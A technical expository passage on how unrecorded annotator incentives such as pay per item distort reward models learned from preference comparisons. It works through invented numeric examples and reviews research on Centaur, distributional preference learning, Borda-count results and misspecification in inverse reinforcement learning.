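Economists who study choices among distinct options usually treat a price or wage as one more attribute of the option. Jern and colleagues use the same structure for choices among boxed lunches and candies, adding up the utilities of each option's attributes. These utilities can be positive, as for candy, or negative, as for an electric shock. Money is then another term in the sum, with coefficient b.

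In another invented example, annotators can take an ordinary batch of work or one with disturbing content that pays more. When the disturbing batch pays 20 cents more per item, 60% of them take it. When it pays 10 cents more, 40% do. The log-odds are 0.4 in the first case and −0.4 in the second, so ten cents is worth 0.8 and b is 0.08 per cent of money. At the higher rate, the extra pay contributes 20 × 0.08 = 1.6 to the total of 0.4, so the disturbing content must contribute −1.2. Dividing one coefficient by the other gives its money value:

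1.2 / 0.08 = 15 cents.

The disturbing batch must therefore pay an extra 15 cents per item for half the annotators to accept it. Like the 10-cent value of the quality gap earlier, this figure does not depend on the scale parameter, as long as people take equal care at both rates. This makes it identifiable even though the size of the utilities is not.

Jern and colleagues infer utilities from choices with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each possible preference by the probability that a person with that preference would make the observed choice. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that an annotator doesn't mind the disturbing content or minds it by 1.2. At 20 cents extra, the probability that she would take the batch is 83% in the first case and 60% in the second. If she takes it, the probability that she doesn't mind rises only to 58%, because the pay is a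 good enough reason to accept even if she does mind. If she refuses, the probability that she minds rises to 70%. A method that accounts for the payment can therefore treat a refusal of good money as stronger evidence than an acceptance.

The payment has to vary for reasons unrelated to the work. If the platform pays more only when the material is worse, severity is a confounder, and money will seem to attract people less than it does. The formula also assumes that every cent counts equally, which Holt and Laury's results contradict for large sums. It further assumes that pay doesn't change base utility, which may not hold for a volunteer who enjoyed the work unpaid.

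For the demanding form, the analyst would have to set a price for the minute it takes to write a reason. At 15 cents, b is 0.1. A wrong price would distort b but not A's base lead of 1, which comes from the plain form alone.

### Making the condition an input

A model can also take a label for the condition as input, along with the answers. For the invented data, it would learn that A leads by 1 on the plain form and trails by 0.5 on the demanding one. The label can represent any effect of the incentive, including a reversal, without converting minutes into cents. The only assumption is that the label covers every relevant difference between the conditions.

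However, the analyst learns less about how the incentive works. The condition label doesn't distinguish an annotator who avoided the extra writing from one who stopped reading carefully. The analyst also can't use it to predict choices on a third form that requires two written reasons, whereas a payment coefficient would at least give an estimate. Someone still has to decide which condition's scores to use when training an AI system.

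A description in words could overcome the problem of new conditions, because a model that understands the description might predict choices under a payment structure it has never seen. The best-known attempt at a model that reads an experiment's instructions is Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, transcribed 160 psychology experiments into text. Each text gives the instructions, followed by everything one participant saw and did, trial by trial. The collection, called Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict each choice from the text that came before it:

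P(next choice, given the instructions, what the person has seen and the person's earlier choices).

Centaur outputs a probability for each possible response, with no separate base utility. Binz and colleagues tested it on participants whose data they had kept out of training. On average, it assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. (These are geometric means, calculated from average log-likelihoods.) Centaur also predicted choices better than Llama and the psychologists' models when a familiar task had a new cover story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships, and when a task with two options gained a third.

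The instructions in Psych-101 follow the original studies as closely as possible, but Binz and colleagues simplified them where they thought it appropriate. They may have cut a sentence about pay from the instructions for some experiments.

### Does Centaur use its instructions?

A model can predict choices well without understanding the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could beat the specialised models even when the text described no task. They attribute much of its advantage to patterns in the order of a person's choices. For example, someone who has pressed the same key five times may well press it again, whatever the experiment is about.

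Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur predicts people best. One version removed the instructions, and another replaced them with an instruction to always answer J. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks in both versions. When only the participant's earlier choices remained, it still beat them on two of the four. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions.

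But Centaur predicted choices significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it was using some of the information that the alterations removed. The instruction to answer J is also a questionable test, because the trials in the text showed that participants had not followed such an instruction, and a model meant to predict their choices should ignore it.

The most detailed test used smaller models trained on the same data. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, removed information step by step from the texts of 27 experiments and measured how much of the models' predictive advantage over chance survived. On their scale, 1 means that nothing is lost and 0 means that the model does no better than giving every option the same probability:

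| What the models could read | Advantage kept |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything but the instructions | 0.84 |
| Trials with details replaced by phrases such as "some points" | −0.12 |
| Earlier choices only | −0.26 |

The negative figures mean that the models did worse than chance. Earlier choices were therefore not enough on average, though they had been for some tasks in the earlier studies. The models depended mostly on the details of each trial, such as the objects a person saw and the points she won.

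These results are only partly encouraging for representing incentives. The models use the points won on a trial, but the rule that turns points into money would usually be in the instructions, and the models perform almost as well without those. An annotator comparing two AI answers may not see any points, so a description of her pay might be the model's only information about the incentive.

Despite the 0.84, a model might still respond to a change in pay. If most participants in an experiment read the same instructions, a model can recognise the experiment from its trials and predict almost as well without the instructions. A better test would change only the sentence about payment. For Holt and Laury's lotteries at 20 times the original scale, a model that uses the payment rule should predict about one more safe choice when that sentence describes the prizes as real instead of imaginary.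 Liu and Ding, like Oh and Gobet, removed or replaced the instructions as a whole, so their results do not isolate the effect of the payment sentence.

An unfamiliar payment structure would be harder still. All fourteen of Oh and Gobet's trained models predicted choices in the Psych-101 experiments better than the study's best language model that lacked that training. Only three of the fourteen did so in eighteen experiments from outside Psych-101. Larger models did better on these new experiments, while size made little difference on familiar ones. A bonus for agreeing with other annotators may be very different from anything in Psych-101, and a model's accuracy on Psych-101 is weak evidence of how well it would predict choices made under such a bonus.

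### Treating the condition as unknown

Datasets often omit the condition under which people chose. A model can then include a latent variable, which affects the choices but does not appear in the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues write the utility of an answer A as u(A, z), where z is the hidden context. They assume that a person always picks the answer with the higher utility in the context at hand, so the probability of choosing A over another answer is the share of contexts in which A has the higher utility. Ordinary decision noise also counts as hidden context, because the data don't record things like a passing lapse of attention.

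They introduced distributional preference learning in 2023 to detect such influences. It gives each answer a distribution of possible scores instead of a single score. In the simpler version, the network produces two numbers for each answer, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which together describe a bell curve. To predict a comparison, the method supposes that A and B each draw a score from their own curve and that the higher score wins:

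P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number into a probability much as L does. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Estimating the spread requires combining comparisons across several pairs of answers, because a close vote on a single pair could come from similar means or from wide curves. Suppose A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while B and C have means of 0 and −2 and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. A beats B 69% of the time and B almost always beats C, yet A beats C only 93% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a single score, can't fit this pattern, because an answer that usually beats B would have to beat C even more often than B does. A's wide curve explains the pattern, since some annotators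 may love A while others, perhaps paid differently, think it is worse than C.

The second version replaces the bell curve with a probability for each score in a fixed set. This allows two peaks, such as one at a high score from annotators who read an answer and one at a low score from those who glance at it. In both versions, the spread represents disagreement caused by hidden context, so it would remain even with unlimited comparisons.

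The method summarises the spread across a whole dataset with a measure of explained variance:

r² = V / (V + S).

V is the variance of the mean scores across answers, and S is the average variance of each answer's score distribution. If V is 4 and S is 1, r² is 0.8. If S rises to 4, r² falls to 0.5, and half of the variation in scores comes from something that isn't in the model's input.

Siththaranjan and colleagues first checked the method on artificial data in which a hidden coin flip affected only some of the options, and it gave wide distributions to those options. They then turned to HH-RLHF, a public collection of comparisons between chatbot answers. For half of the data, annotators had chosen the more helpful and honest answer, and for the other half the less harmful one. Without a record of which instruction applied, the purpose of a comparison is hidden context. The explained variance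 fell when the researchers combined the halves:

| Training data | r², bell curve | r², fixed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The spread can also help a developer avoid risky answers. One test used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers and measured how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. A standard reward model trained on the combined data did so for 25% of the prompts, and the fixed-score version did so for 32% when comparing mean scores. Comparing the low end of each distribution instead, at the score an answer would fall below only 1% of the time, reduced the figure to 13%. Harmful answers that looked helpful to some annotators and dangerous to others had very low scores at that point. With this low-end comparison, the model picked the more helpful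 answer to ordinary questions 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the standard model.

A low r² does not identify the cause of the disagreement, which could be two payment structures, two groups with different tastes, or instructions that people read in two ways. There is also no natural threshold for concern, since the two versions gave quite different values for the same data and even the single-purpose halves were well below 1. The comparison in the table is informative because the researchers already knew what they had mixed.

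The method also needs the hidden context to vary. If all 200 annotators in the invented data had used the demanding form, most would have picked B, and their choices would have looked like ordinary evidence that B is better. A bonus that influences everyone in the same direction creates no extra disagreement for the method to detect.

### Keeping each person's choices together

Distributional preference learning draws the scores for different answers separately, so it doesn't preserve which scores came from the same annotator. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues call this missing information persistent annotator identity. Suppose half the annotators give steps A and B a score of 1 and step C a score of 0, while the other half do the reverse. Every step then has the same distribution, an even chance of 1 or 0. A robot that does A and then B earns 2 points from the first group and none from the second,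 but one that does B and then C earns 1 point from each. The separate distributions cannot distinguish the plan that favours one group from the plan that treats both equally.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues consider this less of a problem for chatbots, where each answer stands alone. It still matters for incentives, because someone paid piece rates is probably paid that way for a whole shift, and a tendency that runs through all of one person's choices is easier to notice when those choices are grouped together than when they are scattered across an anonymous dataset.

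The direct solution is to give each annotator her own scores:

P(annotator i picks A over B) = L(uᵢ(A) − uᵢ(B)).

This requires an annotator identifier for every comparison, and either enough comparisons from each annotator or a model that pools information across annotators. It also assumes that each annotator's scores stay the same. If an annotator's pay never changes, the model treats its influence as part of her personal taste.

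Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues' method, Pareto Optimal Preference Learning, searches for reward functions that each represent a whole point of view, without using identifiers. It starts with a random pool of reward functions and goes through the recorded comparisons in random order. At each comparison, it keeps only the functions that agree with it, skipping any comparison that would eliminate all the remaining functions. The survivor goes into a new pool. The method repeats this with new random orders until the new pool is full, then changes the functions slightly at random and starts again. Because a different comparison comes first each time, functions that suit a minority can survive as well as those that suit the majority.

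The output is a set of complete reward functions, which should include one for each group of like-minded annotators. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that the best policy (rule for choosing actions) for each group is among the candidates the search is meant to find, but the proof assumes that people make no errors. Hurried annotators do make errors, and if those errors are consistent, such as always favouring a confident tone, these annotators could appear in the output as a group that prefers that tone.

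Work on models of psychology experiments also needs data that follow individuals. Oh and Gobet point out that neither Psych-101 nor its larger successor, Psych-201, includes data from the same person in more than one experiment, so an analyst can't separate the influence of the person from that of the task. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) uses data that link two tasks by the same participant. Given descriptions of both tasks and what the participant did in the first, the model predicts her choices in the second. If the same person did one task for a flat fee and the other for a bonus, such data could help distinguish her usual preferences from her response to the pay.

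## What does a model learn when the incentives are left out?

A developer with no record of how annotators were paid can still fit a reward model, and she won't be able to tell from the fit that anything is missing. In an invented example, annotators compare a long answer with a short one. The long answer is better, with a base utility that is higher by 1. An annotator can pick the short answer after a glance, but she has to read the long one to the end before she picks it. Annotators on hourly pay lose nothing by reading, and 73% of them choose the long answer. Annotators paid per item earn nothing for the extra minutes, which lowers the utility of choosing the long answer by 1.5. Its total utility for them is therefore 0.5 below the short answer's, and 38% choose it.

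### One score for two kinds of pay

The developer's file has no column for pay, so the model pools the two groups. If a share s of the labels comes from annotators on pay per item, then

P(long over short) = (1 − s) × 0.731 + s × 0.378,

and the fitted lead of the long answer is the log-odds of that probability:

| Labels from pay per item | Choices of the long answer | Fitted lead of the long answer |
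|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 1.00 |
| 25% | 64% | 0.59 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.22 |
| 65% | 50% | 0.00 |
| 80% | 45% | −0.21 |
| 100% | 38% | −0.50 |

The lead reaches zero when s is (0.731 − 0.5) / (0.731 − 0.378), or about 65%. Above that share, the model ranks the short answer higher, even though both groups have the same base utilities and think the long answer is better. Collecting more labels from the same mix makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the error.

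Testing the model on new labels doesn't reveal the problem either, as long as the mix of pay stays the same. A model trained on labels that come 80% from annotators paid per item predicts that 45% of annotators will choose the long answer, and in the next batch 45% do. If the developer then moves everyone to hourly pay, 73% choose it, so the prediction is off by 28 points, and the model still ranks the wrong answer first. A model trained only on hourly labels would be off by 35 points if everyone moved to pay per item, but it would still rank the right answer first.

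The error can also extend beyond this pair. If long answers lose whenever annotators are in a hurry, a reward model may learn to penalize length itself, even on questions for which nobody has compared answers.

### Variation that favours neither answer

Pay per item distorts the fitted utilities here because it always counts against the long answer. An influence that affects each answer half the time also distorts them, though less seriously. In another invented case, the button for the left-hand answer is quicker to press, and the time saved is worth 1.5 to annotators in a hurry. The form puts the answers on the left or right at random, so the better answer of each pair gets the extra 1.5 half the time and the worse answer gets it the other half.

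Suppose the better answer leads by 1, and its position adds 1.5 on the left and subtracts 1.5 on the right. Its total lead is then 2.5 on the left, where it wins 92% of the time, and −0.5 on the right, where it wins 38%. These average to 65%, so a model that isn't given the positions fits a lead of 0.62 instead of 1. The position effects don't cancel out because the better answer would win 73% of the time without them, and a probability that high has less room to rise than to fall. Being on the left therefore adds only 19 points, while being on the right removes 35.

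This flattening affects all the utilities, but not in proportion. A true lead of 2 becomes 1.37 and a true lead of 4 becomes 3.18, so no single correction factor would restore them. It also slightly breaks the rule that leads add up. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, the log-odds for each pair are 0.62, which add up to 1.25, but the log-odds for A over C are 1.37. The difference changes the predicted choices by two percentage points, which an analyst could easily miss.

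If the developer compares every pair equally often, flattening doesn't change the ranking, because an answer with a larger true lead still wins more often. Flattening doesn't change money values either. If the developer has recorded a payment that comes with one of the answers, annotators split evenly at the same amount with or without the button. Comparisons between datasets are less reliable. An analyst who finds a lead of 1 on a form with equal buttons and 0.62 on this one might conclude that the second group of annotators was less careful, since a smaller scale parameter would look almost the same.

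### Why the model counts wins

The theory of hidden context covers both cases. As the previous section explained, Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that a person picks whichever option has the higher utility in the hidden context z. Each comparison comes with its own random draw of z. Let O(A, B, z) be 1 if u(A, z) is greater than u(B, z), 0 if it is smaller, and ½ if the two are the same. Then

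p(A over B) = the average of O(A, B, z) over the distribution of z.

In the example of the two answers, z includes the annotator's payment structure. The learner must give each option A a single score, û(A), whatever the value of z.

The Borda count, the voting rule that standard fitting follows, gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. This is equivalent to ranking options by their average rate of winning against the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof that fitting produces this ranking assumes unlimited data, every pair compared equally often, and a model flexible enough to give each option any score. In outline, it starts from the condition for the best fit. The total penalty is smallest where a small change in any score no longer reduces it, and for each option A this means

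the sum of L(û(A) − û(C)) over all other options C = the sum of p(A over C) over all other options C.

The left side is the total of the win rates that the model predicts for A, and the right side is the total of A's actual win rates. The best fit therefore matches each option's average win rate, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. If û(A) is greater than û(B), the model predicts more wins for A than for B against any third option, and it predicts that A beats B more than half the time. A's predicted total is therefore higher, and since predicted and actual totals match, its actual total is higher too. Options with equal scores have equal totals for the same reason, so the rankings by score and by average win rate are identical. The argument still works with a penalty on large scores, because the penalty adds a term to the left side that also rises with û(A).

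With only two options, the one that wins more than half the time ranks first, so the long answer drops to second when its share falls below 50%.

### Winning often is not the same as being worth more

Many people would prefer to rank options by expected utility, the average of u(A, z) over contexts. That ranking can disagree with the model's because a win counts the same whether the preference behind it is weak or strong. In an invented example, annotators skim 60% of comparisons and favour A by 1 unit in these. They read the other 40% carefully, notice that B warns of a dangerous drug interaction, and favour B by 10. B's expected utility is higher by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4. But A wins 60% of the time, so the model gives A a lead of 0.41, however strongly the careful readers favour B.

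This example works only if people always choose the option they favour at that moment. With Bradley–Terry noise in each context, the skimmers, who favour A by 1, would pick it only 73% of the time. A would then win 44% of all comparisons, and the model would rank B first. Noise helps here because weak preferences are reversed in more votes than strong ones, but it doesn't remove the problem. If the skimmers favoured A by 3, A would win 57% of comparisons even with the noise, while B would still have the higher expected utility, by 2.2.

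Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather see other content than information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Omitting this information makes the answers slightly better for the majority but much worse for the students who need the money, and a model fitted to everyone's choices would favour omitting it.

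The model's ranking of two options can also depend on a third. In another of the paper's examples, A is worth 10 in 60% of contexts and 0 in the rest, B is worth 3 in 90% and 1 in the rest, and C is always worth 2. The expected utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, and A beats each of the others 60% of the time. But B beats C 90% of the time, which gives B an average win rate of 65%, compared with 60% for A. The model therefore ranks B first, although it would rank A first without C. The weak answers a developer includes can thus change which strong answer the model ranks first.

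No fitting procedure can recover expected utility from comparisons in general, as an example with two options shows. Suppose A is always worth 0. In one population, B is worth 3 or −1 with equal probability, so its expected utility is 1. In another, B is worth 1 or −3 with equal probability, so its expected utility is −1. Both populations choose B half the time, so any procedure must give the same result for both.

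Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an option's Borda count equals its average percentile when all the options are ranked in each context, which limits the influence of extreme utilities. This can be an advantage because, as they point out, following the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

For incentives, however, the developer wants the base utility rather than expected utility, because any average over payment structures includes the reading cost. In the example of the long and short answers, suppose 80% of the labels come from annotators paid per item. The long answer's total lead, averaged over annotators, is then 1 − 0.8 × 1.5 = −0.2, so ranking by expected utility also puts the short answer first.

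Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data. Each option was a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, its utility was the number itself. From 0.8 up, a hidden coin flip made its utility either twice the number or zero, so its expected utility was still the number. By the definition of the Borda count, an option at 0.79 wins about 89% of its comparisons and one at 0.81 wins only about 46%, although the second has slightly higher expected utility. The scores from standard preference learning closely followed the Borda count.

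In their chatbot experiment, mixing two kinds of real judgments made a reward model more likely to prefer harmful answers than training on harmlessness alone. A model trained only on comparisons about harmlessness scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 4% of the trick prompts. A model trained only on helpfulness did so for 52%, and training on both without the labels gave the 25% mentioned earlier. But on ordinary questions, the harmlessness model picked the more helpful answer about half the time, no better than chance, so a developer needs both kinds of judgment.

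### When the incentive goes with the item

So far, every annotator has judged the same pairs, whatever her pay. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) addresses data in which different annotators see different pairs. It likens each pair of answers to a medical treatment. An annotator would make some choice for every possible pair, but the developer sees only her choices for the pairs she was given. To predict how she would have judged the others, the developer needs assumptions about how pairs were assigned to annotators.

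One assumption is that no hidden factor, or confounder, affects both which options a person faces and which one she chooses. One example is a chatbot whose users write the questions and then judge the answers. Medical experts ask about specialised topics and tend to like the answers they get, which are full of technical terms. A model trained without data on which users are experts could predict that anyone who asks about medicine will prefer technical language.

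If the developer has recorded the confounder, she can compare people who share the same value of it. This requires overlap, meaning every kind of person must have some chance of seeing every kind of pair. Two annotators rarely judge exactly the same text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ask for overlap in the features that matter to people, such as topic, length and correctness. If the experts never judge a plain answer, the developer cannot learn from their choices how much they like plain answers, however much data she collects.

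Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's main experiment used the same collection of chatbot comparisons as Siththaranjan and colleagues. In the original data, annotators who judged harmlessness mostly saw questions meant to provoke harmful answers, and those who judged helpfulness mostly saw ordinary requests. Siththaranjan and colleagues had broken this link by asking GPT-3.5 to label half the data with the opposite goal. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used the extra labels to build training sets of 30,000 comparisons with different strengths of link, from 50% of questions matching the annotator's goal (no link) to 100%. They then tested the reward models on mismatched comparisons, such as a harmlessness judgment of an ordinary request.

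All three of the paper's models received the annotator's goal. The basic model took it as one more input. The second turned each answer into a shared set of features, then scored those features with a separate network for each goal. The third added a network that predicted the goal from the shared features, and training discouraged features that made this prediction easy. The aim was to keep the model from using the type of question as a substitute for the goal.

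| Question type matched goal in training | Basic model | Separate scoring | Separate scoring, goal removed from features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The figures give accuracy on mismatched comparisons, where guessing would score 50%. The more elaborate designs helped when there was some overlap, but did slightly worse than the basic model when there was none. On matched comparisons, the basic model's accuracy instead rose from 60.9% to 64.1% as the link became complete. A developer who tested only on data like her training data would therefore have seen accuracy rise while the model got worse at handling new combinations.

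The experiment probably understates the problem for hidden incentives, since the models were given each annotator's goal and a developer often doesn't know her annotators' pay. The labels for mismatched comparisons are imperfect too. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 agreed with the original annotators only 63% of the time when it used the same goal. Comparing accuracy between matched and mismatched data is therefore risky, but the decline within each column of the table is good evidence.

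A bonus for a particular kind of item can create the same problem. For example, a platform might pay a bonus for each routine question that an annotator finishes within a minute, but pay by the hour for medical questions. Annotators who read the long answer to a routine question take too long to earn the bonus, which adds the same cost of 1.5 as before. They have a base lead of 1 for long answers on both topics, but they choose the long answer 73% of the time for medical questions and 38% for routine ones. The topic is part of a reward model's input, so the model learns that people want detailed medical answers and short answers to everything else. The developer may never check this conclusion because it sounds reasonable.

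Recording the bonus wouldn't help, because it never varies within a topic. If the platform left the bonus off a random tenth of the routine questions, annotators would choose the long answer 73% of the time on those, and the developer could tell that their taste was the same on both topics. The tenth has to be random because, if annotators can pick their own work from a queue, those who most want the money will choose the items with a bonus, and the groups will then differ in more than their pay.

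### Accurate predictions from the wrong preferences

The pooled model in the first example predicted new labels perfectly but ranked the answers in the wrong order. Steinhardt and Evans argue in a post on the AI Alignment Forum that this is a general danger in inferring goals from behaviour. Algorithms learn by predicting what people do, but nobody observes the preferences themselves, so nothing directly corrects a mistake about them.

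They imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her actions correctly on 99% of the days. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but a few small mistakes about her plan would bring it below 99%, and a developer who chose between the two by accuracy would then keep the wrong one. The error matters once a shortcut to the goal appears, because the first model predicts that she will carry on with the boring task. Paid work creates much the same problem if the wages arrive at the end of the month and aren't in the data.

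Steinhardt and Evans doubt that a model with the right explanation of someone's behavior will always end up predicting it better. They accept that the expectation is reasonable, since someone working towards a goal behaves differently in detail from someone enjoying herself. But they cite early language models, where simple models of word sequences predicted text better than models built on grammatical structure, even though linguists had good reason to think the structure was real.

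One of their simulations shows how a wrong model can strongly favor a false conclusion. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last one. The first model assumes that she acts in her own best interest, apart from random noise. After six days of delay, it gives a very high probability that finishing matters less to her than avoiding the work. When she finishes, it attributes the whole sequence to noise and returns to roughly its starting estimate. A model that allows for procrastination never gives a high probability that she doesn't care.

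More varied data would help with Alice, but Steinhardt and Evans don't think it would always be enough. They describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment were available. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of situations, including many that never occur. People can still doubt that theory because of what they know about addiction, but that knowledge doesn't come from Bob's choices. Similarly, if annotators were paid per item in every job they ever did, a model in which they preferred short answers would predict their choices without systematic error, but it would still be wrong about which answer they thought was better.

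Steinhardt and Evans suggest that people's decisions tend to fit their values better when they put more resources into deciding. That is a reason to trust hourly labels more than hurried ones, although the students in Nairobi who took longer over their answers still made most of the same mistakes.

### How far a small error can mislead

The reading cost of 1.5 is large, but Skalse and Abate show that even a small omission can cause a large error when goals are inferred from sequences of actions. They describe the learner's assumption about how preferences lead to behaviour as a function f, and the true relationship as a function g. If a person's true reward function is R, the learner observes the behaviour g(R) and infers a reward function R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). In the example of the two answers, f is the plain Bradley–Terry model and g includes the reading cost.

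The results depend on what counts as a small error in R′. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) treats two reward functions as equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order, or more loosely if they have the same best policies. Under either definition, two reward functions are simply equivalent or not, so *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead uses a distance from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the distance between R and R′ is small, someone who follows R′ instead of R is guaranteed to lose little relative to the range of possible outcomes.

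There is a proof that a behavioural model tolerates small errors in observed behaviour only if very different reward functions always lead to clearly different behaviour. No continuous model, meaning one in which tiny changes in reward cause only tiny changes in behaviour, meets this condition, and the standard noisy-choice models are all continuous. With these models, an arbitrarily small error in observed behaviour can put the inferred reward at a distance of almost 1 from the true reward.

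If option A's utility is 0.01 higher than option B's, people choose A 50.25% of the time, and if it is 0.01 lower, they choose A 49.75% of the time. An unrecorded incentive that changed half a percent of choices would reverse the ranking. The distance counts this reversal as a complete error because it ignores the size of the utilities. Such errors can matter even when the fitted utilities are nearly equal, because those utilities are relative to decision noise. Someone with a strong preference who is barely paying attention also chooses each option close to 50% of the time.

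Small mistakes about the person's situation can be just as serious. Suppose an action gains 900 points now and loses 1,000 at the next step, and the person counts next-step points at 0.9 of their value. The two amounts cancel, so she is indifferent to the action. A learner who assumes a discount factor of 0.91 calculates a net loss of 10, so it must change the rewards to explain her indifference. The amounts that cancel can be arbitrarily large, so even a tiny mistake about the discount factor can outweigh everything else. Skalse and Abate show that any mistake about the discount factor, or about how actions lead to new situations, allows a distance of 0.5 or more between the true and inferred rewards. A learner who was slightly wrong about how often careless work leads to an audit would be making the second kind of mistake.

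These results describe worst cases, so a model fails the test if even one pair of reward functions confuses the learner, though it might do well on almost all others. Skalse and Abate note that ruling out implausible reward functions might remove some of the bad cases, provided the true one stays in. The results on discounting and new situations don't apply to a single comparison of two AI answers, where the choice has no later consequences. Overall, the results are a reason not to assume that an almost correct account of someone's incentives will give almost correct preferences, but they don't show how large the errors usually are.

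### When leaving the incentive out does no harm

An incentive that adds the same amount to both options, as the flat 30 cents per item did, cancels out of the difference between them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make the same point about the question annotators see, whose effect cancels if it adds equally to both answers. They think this is rare in practice because the question usually changes which features people want. For instance, a good summary should be more concise than a good piece of creative writing.

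An incentive can also favour different options in different contexts without changing the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard fitting ranks options by expected utility if the options' deviations from their own averages are independent and identically distributed, and the distribution meets a mild condition that rules out unusual cases. If the incentive also adds the same average amount to every option, this ranking matches the ranking by base utility. Pay per item doesn't add the same average amount to every option, because it counts only against long answers.

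A change in how carefully people judge doesn't affect the ranking if it applies equally to everyone. Skalse and Abate report that a learner can assume any value of the scale parameter and still rank policies correctly. Their result doesn't cover cases where careful and hurried people judge different pairs. Suppose A is truly better than C by 2, and B is better than C by 1. If hurried annotators with a k of 0.25 compare A with C, and careful annotators with a k of 1 compare B with C, the log-odds are 0.5 for A and 1 for B. The model then ranks B above A, even though nobody was paid to favour either.

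A small incentive can reverse the ranking of two answers that are close in quality, even if it is too weak to do so when one is clearly better. If the reading cost were 0.8 instead of 1.5, annotators on pay per item would still choose the long answer 55% of the time, and every mix of pay would give the right ranking. But if the long answer were better by only 0.5, annotators on pay per item would choose it less than half the time. A reward model trained on many pairs could therefore rank clearly different answers correctly and still get close ones wrong.

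Finally, the developer may only want to forecast choices under the same conditions. If 80% of next month's labels will again come from labelers paid per item, the pooled model's prediction of 45% is correct, and a forecast from the base utility alone would be worse.

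## How well do models of laboratory choices predict choices made online?

In the invented example, a model predicted well until the annotators moved from pay per item to hourly pay. Research on choices between gambles offers a real case, with similar choices collected from students in a laboratory and from paid workers online. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, trained models on each set of choices and tested them on the other.

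### The two datasets

The laboratory dataset, CPC15, comes from a 2015 competition to predict people's choices. The organisers recruited 446 students at the Technion and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Each student faced 30 problems and chose between the same two gambles 25 times in each. After the first five choices in a problem, the screen also showed what the other gamble would have paid. Students received a fee for turning up plus the result of one of their choices, drawn at random.

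Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues collected the online dataset, choices13k, for *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) because they thought the laboratory data too scarce to train and test machine-learning models properly. They gave workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, new problems drawn from the same range of possible gambles. The workers lived in the United States and had completed at least 500 earlier tasks, with 95% of their work accepted. The researchers excluded anyone who chose the gamble on the same side of the screen more than 80% of the time.

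| | CPC15 | choices13k |
|---|---|---|
| People | Students in Israel | Mechanical Turk workers in the United States |
| Problems | 150 | About 13,000 |
| Choices per person | 750 | 200 |
| People per problem | About 90 | About 16 |
| Pay | A show-up fee plus the full result of one random choice; 45 shekels (about $12) on average | $0.75 plus 10% of the winnings from one random problem |

### What happened when the models changed places

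For each problem, the models predict the share of choices that go to one of the gambles. Thomas and colleagues measured the error by squaring the difference between the predicted and observed shares, averaging over problems and multiplying by 100. A model that was off by 10 percentage points on every problem would score 1.00.

Their main model was a neural network. Since 150 problems are too few to train one from scratch, they first trained it to imitate BEAST, a psychological model that combines the average payout of each gamble with several rules of thumb, such as avoiding likely regret. They then trained one copy of the network on the students' choices and another on the online choices. The errors below are for problems they kept out of training. CPC18 is a later laboratory competition with new problems, which Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019) describe in *Predicting human decisions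 with behavioral theories and machine learning*.

| Model | CPC15 (laboratory) | CPC18 (laboratory) | choices13k (online) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on CPC15 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 2.77 |
| BEAST | 0.98 | 0.76 | 2.53 |
| Random forest trained on CPC15 | 1.10 | 1.62 | 1.76 |
| Network trained on choices13k | 1.38 | 1.56 | 1.00 |

The typical error of the network trained on laboratory choices rose from about 7 percentage points on CPC15 to about 17 on the online choices. That network did nearly as well on CPC18 as on CPC15, so new problems alone do not explain the rise. The network trained on online choices did worse on both sets of laboratory choices than on the online ones.

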